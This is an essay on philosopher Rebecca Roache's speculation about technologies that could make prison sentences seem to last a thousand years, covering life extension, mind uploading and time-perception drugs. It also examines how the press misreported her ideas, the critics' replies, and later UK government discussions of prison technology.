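Present-day prisons give little reason to hope that more time inside would reform people. *Aging Out of Criminal Justice* argues that the longer people spend in American prisons, the more traumatised and unstable they are when they return to society. Released prisoners over 55 do have the lowest rates of rearrest, but this may be because they are older, not because prison has reformed them. Maher points out that a treatment that slowed ageing might also make people grow out of crime later. A prisoner could then spend decades inside and still come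 out at an age when people commit many crimes.

If centuries in prison did reform someone completely, the case for releasing him would be very strong. He would no longer be dangerous, and the changes that made him safe would also have made him less like the person who committed the crime.

### A thousand years in a working day

Mind uploading would let a prisoner serve a long sentence without a long-lived body, but nobody has uploaded a human mind. In 2025 researchers published a wiring map of about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. A human brain is roughly a million times that volume, and simulating one would take more than a wiring map.

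Roache took the idea of speeding up an uploaded mind from Nick Bostrom, who used the term "speed superintelligence" for an intelligence like a human's that runs much faster. He wrote that at ten thousand times human speed, such a mind could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A thousand-year sentence is about 8.77 million hours, so at a million times normal speed it would take about 8.8 hours, slightly more than the eight and a half that Bostrom and Roache gave. At ten thousand times, it would take about 36.5 days.

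Roache suggested that a few more hours could then provide several centuries of rehabilitation. At the millionfold speed, the prisoner would experience about 340 years in three hours. She noted that this would be much cheaper than keeping someone in prison for 1,000 years of real time. But if the rehabilitation failed, the public would have been safe from the prisoner for only a day.

The speed would also make mistakes very hard to correct. Each second outside would be more than 11 days for the prisoner. If the simulation developed a painful fault and a technician took one minute to fix it, the prisoner would suffer for almost two years. A one-hour appeal hearing would last 114 years for the prisoner. The state could pause the simulation during the hearing, but someone would first have to notice that the prisoner needed one. The possibility of review that European judges require for whole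 life prisoners would be of very little use if most of the sentence was over before anyone looked at the case.

The identity problem is more basic, and it has at least three possible answers. If scanning transfers a person to the computer, the murderer serves the sentence. If the scan destroys the brain and the simulated mind is a new person, the state has killed the murderer and imprisoned someone else for 1,000 years. If the scan leaves the brain intact and makes a copy, the copy serves the sentence and the murderer goes unpunished.

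The copy didn't exist when the murder took place, which is a reason to think it doesn't deserve punishment too, even though it has the murderer's character and remembers committing the crime. And if every copy deserved the full sentence, the state could multiply the amount of deserved punishment just by making more copies, which is absurd.

Roache seems right to doubt that anyone will settle this, because asking the simulated mind wouldn't help. It would have the murderer's memories and would presumably insist it was the murderer, whichever of the three answers was correct. A volunteer might accept the risk for the chance of a longer life. But a court should be sure it is punishing the right person, and here it couldn't even rule out that it was carrying out an execution.

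### Making time pass more slowly

The third way to lengthen a sentence is to make it seem longer. The 2013 post proposed doing this through prison design. The pill came up only when Andersen asked Roache whether it would be unethical to tinker with a murderer's brain to make a sentence feel 1,000 years long, and she said one could imagine such a drug.

She then pointed out that it might not be necessary to interfere with the brain directly. In the excerpt that Gizmodo Australia republished, she mentioned a prison in the Spanish Civil War that used modern art to make the surroundings unpleasant, and cells designed to feel more claustrophobic. Interrogators sometimes use constant or unusual lighting to make people lose track of time, but the aim is to make them more pliable, not to punish them. She hadn't found any prison that tried to make time seem slower.

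The research cited in the post is about much shorter periods. In a 2011 study, Sylvie Droit-Volet and colleagues used film clips to make people feel frightened, sad or neutral, and asked them to judge brief durations. Time seemed to pass more slowly when people were afraid than when they were sad or felt neutral. Using this effect to make a whole prison sentence feel longer would mean keeping prisoners frightened for years.

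In *Effects of psilocybin on time perception and temporal control of behaviour* (2007), Wittmann, Carter and colleagues tested psilocybin, the drug found in magic mushrooms. They gave 12 healthy volunteers a placebo, a medium dose and a high dose on separate days, without telling them which was which. The volunteers heard a tone lasting between 1.5 and 5 seconds, then heard it again and had to switch it off when they thought it had lasted as long as before. On the high dose, they switched it off too early when the original tone had lasted four seconds or more. The drug made no significant difference for tones of 2.5 seconds or less.

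Wittmann and colleagues called the effects on timing relatively small, and thought the drug had probably disrupted attention and working memory rather than sped up an internal clock. If so, the volunteers may have stopped the tone early because they remembered the first one poorly, rather than because each second felt longer. The high dose also slowed the pace at which they chose to tap a finger, from one tap every 0.69 seconds to one every 0.95. The drug's effects usually wear off within six to eight hours.

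Tapping speed does not measure how long time feels. Even if a drug could make every day of a sentence feel 37 per cent longer, 30 years would feel like only 41. To make 30 years feel like 1,000, the drug would have to make time feel more than 33 times as long, for decades. In 2025 and 2026, laboratory studies of time perception still typically used intervals of seconds. *Physiological Arousal and Its Effects on Time Perception*, a systematic review, notes that many studies of emotion and time explain their results by bodily arousal, but only a limited number have measured it.

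Feeling that 1,000 years have passed is also different from living through 1,000 years. People who take psilocybin sometimes report that minutes seem like hours, but that doesn't mean they have had hours' worth of thoughts. A prisoner who took a stronger drug of this kind might come out after 30 years convinced he had served 1,000. That could be terribly distressing, but he would have lost only 30 years of freedom, the same as a prisoner who never took the drug.

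Davies considered a drug that actually sped up a prisoner's thinking. Everything around the prisoner would seem to slow down, so he would be confined to his own thoughts until the drug wore off. If he thought at 33 times normal speed, a ten-minute visit would seem to take five and a half hours, and the visitor's speech would probably be too slow to follow. Davies thought that if the prisoner could also act faster, the drug would enhance him instead of punishing him. If he couldn't, Davies found it hard to see how this wasn't psychological torture.

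An uploaded prisoner needn't be isolated in this way, because the computer could speed up the simulated surroundings as well. Davies thought 1,000 years of simulated hard labour would still do severe psychological damage, even with no body to injure, and that the state should prohibit it for that reason.

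## Exploring an idea and endorsing it

Months before any newspaper reported Roache's ideas, some readers took her to be recommending harsher punishment. One such reading appears in *And Now For Something Reprehensible* (2013), a post on Fight Aging!, a blog that campaigns for medical treatments against ageing. The post complains that some people hear about rejuvenation and think of a new way to hurt groups they dislike. It also warns that states soon extend the methods they create for the worst offenders to anyone without the influence to escape them.

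The blogger quoted two paragraphs of Roache's post. Roache had assumed that retributive punishment was appropriate "in this case", meaning Daniel Pelka's. The blogger changed this to "some cases" and replaced the reference to Daniel's mother and stepfather with "the worst of offenders". Square brackets marked the changes, but the changes made Roache's reaction to one murder look like a general policy.

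### From the interview to the headlines

Andersen interviewed Roache, Sandberg and Maslen together, and Aeon printed a condensed and edited transcript. Andersen, not Roache, wrote the introduction, which Afflictor reproduced. In it, Andersen wrote that humans might soon be able to create an "artificial hell", and that private prison firms could one day develop drugs to slow time down.

The Daily Mail's version survives in a syndicated copy, *Could we condemn criminals to suffer for hundreds of years?*, in The Sunday Times (Sri Lanka). Aeon had described "a team of scholars led by the philosopher Rebecca Roache", but the Mail called them "a team of scientists". It also presented Andersen's introduction as their findings, attributing the remark about prison firms and drugs to "their research". Roache had told Andersen that "you could imagine" developing a time-slowing pill, but the Mail reported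 her as saying that society might not be far off developing one. CathNews New Zealand's *Biotechnology could let us extend convicts' lives indefinitely* repeated the opening of the Mail's text almost word for word, including the team of scientists.

The Mail also described mind uploading as a scenario the group was exploring, without mentioning Roache's serious doubts that it could ever work as a punishment. It quoted her remark that many people escape long punishments by dying, but left out her next thought, that extending their lives might make the punishment more lenient. And it mixed sentences from the angry 2013 blog post with sentences from the calmer interview five months later, so the two read like a single statement.

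According to the summary that Pickens posted on Slashdot, the Telegraph's story described Roache as "in charge of" the team. The summary quotes her asking why the state shouldn't extend the lives of "particularly odious criminals", but the quotation ends just before she says that it isn't that simple. The summary then gives 30 years as the most severe punishment in UK law, a mistake Roache had acknowledged the previous August.

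Other outlets did better. HuffPost UK correctly called her a philosopher, though its headline described prisoners "literally" serving 1,000 years. Gawker promised "unspeakably horrible new punishment technology" but kept the word "scholars" and quoted her at length. In Philosophy Now's news pages for *May/June 2014*, Roberts (2014) described philosophers thinking about crime and punishment. The American Conservative's *Solitary Confinement's Horrors Laid Bare for Eternity* instead attributed the horrific vision to Andersen. Pacific Standard said Roache hadn't dwelt on the death penalty because the UK uses it "only very, very sparingly", but the UK had abolished it.

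Calling Roache a scientist was probably the most damaging error, because it suggested that she and a team might be making the cruel drug she had only imagined. Not every error began with the Mail, though. Aeon's "led by" was already wrong, since Roache said she was in charge of nobody. She also defended the interview as free of sensationalism, although its title, "Hell on Earth", was sensational.

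The errors lasted for years. Even Gizmodo's podcast *Meanwhile in the Future*, on which Roache appeared after moving to Royal Holloway, University of London, introduced her as "heading up a team of scholars". In May 2018 The Next Web republished the Long and Short interview as *Life-extending tech will force us to rethink punishment*. The interview pointed out that the Mail had wrongly called her a scientist.

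Even so, the story spread again on Twitter in May 2021. Uproxx called the seven-year-old interview "a new piece" and described Roache as overseeing a team. It combined the pill with mind uploading, saying that biotechnology would make prisoners think they had served 1,000 years in an afternoon. It also attributed Bostrom's sentence about a millennium of thinking to Roache, who had quoted it in her post. Many readers compared the idea to "White Christmas", an episode of the television series Black Mirror in which a digital copy of a murderer experiences 1,000 years a minute.

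The Long and Short's own article was sympathetic to Roache, but it also misdescribed the pill. The writer said that prisoners who took it would be back on the streets the next day. Roache had talked about a drug that made a sentence feel longer, and had not suggested that it would let anyone out early.

### The clarification and the record

In her March 2014 clarification, Roache wrote that she endorsed none of the punishments in the interview or the press coverage. She described considering them as "an exercise in philosophy, not a proposal" for changing the justice system. She also wrote that she was a philosopher, not a scientist, and led no team. She worked on the subject partly because it disturbed her that the justice system might adopt such technologies before anyone had assessed their ethics.

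She also answered people who thought that only an evil person could invent these punishments. An episode of Star Trek had shown something very like her uploading scenario, and in a novel by Vernor Vinge the authorities delay criminals' punishment by freezing them in time. She pointed out that nobody seriously thinks the writers were evil. But unlike Roache, novelists don't usually start by asking how to make sure that two real, named people are punished enough.

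The comments under the 2013 post partly support her account. In her reply to Wallace, Roache ruled out any method that turned out to be inhumane. She told another reader that important background issues would need thorough attention before anyone seriously considered "my proposals". She wrote both replies months before the newspapers took an interest, so she didn't invent her reservations to escape bad publicity.

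But "my proposals" seems to conflict with "not a proposal". Her support depended on the methods being humane, and she gave no sign that she would still object to humane ones. In the post itself, she called the couple's prison conditions "a walk in the park", asked how "we" could ensure that such people were "sufficiently punished", and listed four technologies in reply.

A reader called James made much the same point under the clarification. Roache accepted it, saying that the post was much more emotional than anything she usually wrote, and that if she had expected so many readers she would have taken more care to separate "floating an idea and endorsing it". In the note she added to the post on 26 March, she wrote that the post did not make "adequately clear" that she didn't advocate the methods.

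The note understates the post's support for harsher punishment. In August 2013 Roache seems to have wanted a harsher punishment for this couple if someone could find a humane one, though she seems to have been unsure whether anyone could. This goes beyond exploring an idea but falls far short of endorsing torture. By March 2014 she had no interest in making punishment harsher in this way, and the clarification fairly describes her view by then.

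Careless journalists read Roache as approving of such technology, but so did Davies, a critic who had plainly studied the post. He wrote of her "approbation" on Practical Ethics. He also got the order of events wrong, thinking the Aeon interview had reaffirmed the Mail's report, when the Mail had taken its story from Aeon.

André later asked her whether philosophers should state that they don't favour the unethical things they discuss. Roache distinguished between adding a disclaimer and explaining clearly why one is considering an idea. She thought that an author who has given a clear explanation doesn't need a disclaimer, which would be "overkill", and has cause to complain about readers who still get it wrong. This is a sensible rule, but it doesn't help the 2013 post, where she explained that she was considering the technologies because the sentence seemed too light.

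### Schulman's complaint

In The New Atlantis, Ari Schulman criticized Roache and other writers at the Uehiro Centre for imagining a coercive use of biotechnology, giving the arguments for it and almost none against, and making it sound easy to control. When people objected, he wrote, they claimed to be neutral academics who were only asking questions. Schulman agreed that people should discuss dangerous technologies in advance, but he thought this approach fixed everyone's attention on one path until they forgot that they could take another.

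As evidence, Schulman claimed that the post did not mention a single ethical objection, even in passing. This isn't true. Roache noted that scanning a prisoner's brain might kill the prisoner, and she ended by saying that what counted as humane was debatable. But she treated the first point mainly as a practical obstacle to uploading, and she may have added the second later, because she edited the last paragraph after a reader brought up torture. She never argues in the post that any of the four ideas would be wrong. So Schulman exaggerated, but he was right that the post was one-sided.

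His claim that such writers make the technology sound straightforward is weaker, given Roache's doubts about uploading.

Roache replied in the comments. Schulman had based much of his case on the habits of transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human limits, and she said she wasn't one. She also said she couldn't control what "a bunch of hacks" did with an interview. She pointed to a 2008 paper, written long before the row, in which she had argued for assessing technologies before they arrive.

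Schulman answered that her discussion was slanted and misleading about how slanted it was. He wrote that she either naively thought the way people debate the future doesn't matter or was cynically using her academic position as cover for advocacy. Another commenter suggested that the Oxford writers were sincere but had only a rudimentary idea of what serious moral analysis involves.

The charge of cynicism doesn't fit Roache, who had been telling readers since August 2013 that the humane limit needed work. However, the 2008 paper is a poor answer to the rest of the complaint. It is good evidence that she believed in assessing technologies early, but she could have believed that and still written a post that hardly assesses them.

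### The argument for speculating

"Ethics, speculation, and values" (2008) answered the philosopher Alfred Nordmann and other writers who thought ethicists were spending too much time on technologies that might never exist. Nordmann's *If and Then* (2007) developed a talk he had given in Oxford the year before, at a conference on life extension and human enhancement.

Nordmann objected to arguments in which the "if" introduces a technology that may be barely possible and the "then" introduces a problem that demands attention now. By the end of the sentence, the writer has stopped treating the technology as hypothetical. One of his examples was life extension. If people could conquer ageing, it would be reasonable to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. But this question can turn into the claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder, however unlikely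 the research is to succeed.

He also argued that ethical concern is a scarce resource, and that people who direct it at incredible futures neglect the technologies already changing their lives. *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, published in *The New Atlantis* and also cited by Roache, contrasted the proposed field of nanotechnology ethics with bioethics. When bioethics began, the medicine and biotechnology it studied had existed for a long time.

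Roache replied that a ban on speculation would leave scientists without ethical guidance as they worked, and would rule out some of the most important projects in ethics. Even an unlikely outcome can be worth preparing for if it would be bad enough. She called speculation a red herring and argued that ethicists should put their effort wherever it does most to promote what is valuable, whether the subject is current or remote.

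She seems right that waiting for a technology to exist can mean waiting too long. But Nordmann's description fits what happened in 2014 very well, because a pill that "you could imagine" became one that might not be far off. It also fits the last paragraph of Roache's post, where she dropped the "if" and wrote that technology "offers (or will one day offer)" ways to punish people more severely.

In *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, Johnson and Romanis (2023) distinguished several uses of speculation. It can put a present-day issue in a new light, be a first step towards practical work, or have no practical aim. Roache has relied on the first two. She ended the Aeon interview by saying that the goal was to look at today's punishments "through the lens of the future", and said in the clarification that she wanted to assess technologies before anyone used them.

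These defences need different kinds of evidence. Even if nobody ever makes the 1,000-year pill, it can help people think about whether a sentence is bad because of the years it takes or because of how long it feels. It is useful as a warning only if there is some real chance that somebody will make it, and Roache never showed that there was.

### An earlier row about climate change

Roache and Sandberg had been through something similar two years earlier. In *Human engineering and climate change*, Liao, Sandberg and Roache (2012) considered biomedical changes to people that might reduce their effect on the climate or help them adapt to climate change. One idea was to let parents select shorter children, who would eat less and need less fuel to move around.

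That row also began with an interview by Ross Andersen, then writing for The Atlantic. Hickman (2012), in *Bioengineer Humans to Tackle Climate Change, Say Philosophers*, reported that the lead author, Matthew Liao, began receiving abuse within hours. According to Slate's *What if genetic engineering could stop climate change* (2012), the environmentalist Bill McKibben called the modifications the worst climate solutions of all time, and others accused the three of eugenics. The three replied that they wanted people to consider the modifications but did not necessarily favour them.

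A critic in The Conversation wrote that the three "propose genetically modifying humans", and in the next sentence that they wanted people to "seriously consider" it. It's easy to see why the critic treated the two as the same. Michael Cook, on the bioethics site BioEdge, quoted Roache as saying that human engineering might turn out to be "feasible and promising". Someone can call an idea promising without recommending it, but the word isn't neutral. Roache later told Schulman that the paper had argued only for a debate, which could end with everyone deciding that the idea was terrible.

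When André asked about the reaction to her work on punishment, Roache said the same thing had happened with the climate paper. So by January 2014 she had good reason to expect trouble from another interview with Andersen. She could have asked him to print a plain sentence near the top saying she didn't want anyone to do these things. The sentence might not have stopped the Mail, but it would have been harder for other papers to miss.

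### Implants, tags and the internet

Roache complained that the coverage made her look interested only in inventing punishments. The joint paper was also about technology that changes punishment by accident. If mobile phones became chips under the skin, for example, prisons might want to remove them to stop prisoners from contacting people outside. Removal would require surgery, in most cases without consent, and a state that is allowed to operate on prisoners for this reason might find other reasons to do it.

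Internet access raises a similar problem without surgery. As people do more of their work and socialising online, keeping prisoners offline cuts them off from more of ordinary life, although no judge has made the sentence harsher. Roache told The Long and Short that taking away internet access might one day be a human rights abuse. These are better warnings than the 1,000-year sentence, because they could come true even if nobody wants prison to be crueller.

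The same is true of her remarks on electronic tagging, which the Mail ignored. In the part of the interview that Gizmodo Australia republished, she imagined an ankle bracelet that kept its wearer out of places selling alcohol. This might punish someone who enjoyed pubs or help to reform a severe alcoholic, and she noted that such control over behaviour made some people uneasy. England and Wales now use similar tags. The Ministry of Justice's *MoJ Innovation Den 2025* (2025) describes satellite tags that enforce exclusion zones and "sobriety tags" that detect alcohol in the wearer's sweat.

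As of 2026, Roache doesn't seem to have published "Cyborg justice" as either a paper or a book. In the Long and Short interview she said that it was unfinished and "Really it's a book", and that her main finding so far was that people aren't sure what they want from prison. She seemed unbothered by the row, and said that if she had led scientists developing torture methods she would have been "fair game". She was surprised by how many people objected to the very idea of retributive punishment.

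Some of the hardware in her examples came up at a government meeting on 8 May 2025, when the prisons minister, Lord Timpson, and the justice secretary, Shabana Mahmood, met technology suppliers to look for ways to relieve overcrowded prisons. The Ministry of Justice's *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2025) lists 29 organisations besides the host, including Google, Microsoft, Palantir and Serco. The last discussion, scheduled for 25 minutes, was about what the justice system could look like in 2050. Suppliers suggested trackers under the skin, other implants, and robots to manage prisoners' movement and containment.

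The ministry's notes describe these as hypothetical points from suppliers, not suggestions by officials, and record significant ethical concerns, including that misuse could have dystopian results that would be difficult to reverse. The suppliers wanted implants for monitoring people, whereas Roache had worried about prisons removing implants, but both involve the state operating on offenders. UKTN's *Ministry of Justice to pilot crime-fighting tech partnerships* (2025), which reported on the seven firms that pitched to Timpson that July, gives AI home monitoring, smell detectors and transcription tools as examples, but not implants or robot guards.

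The press reported the 2050 discussion in June 2026, more than a year after the meeting. In the headline, *Microchip prisoners to track their movements 24/7, tech bosses tell minister*, Tomlinson (2026) attributed the idea to the firms, but began the article by saying that it had been floated "within the Government". A few hours later, LondonLovesBusiness published *Ministers consider microchips for offenders in high-tech crime crackdown* (2026). The government had not announced any plan to put microchips in offenders or replace prison officers with robots.
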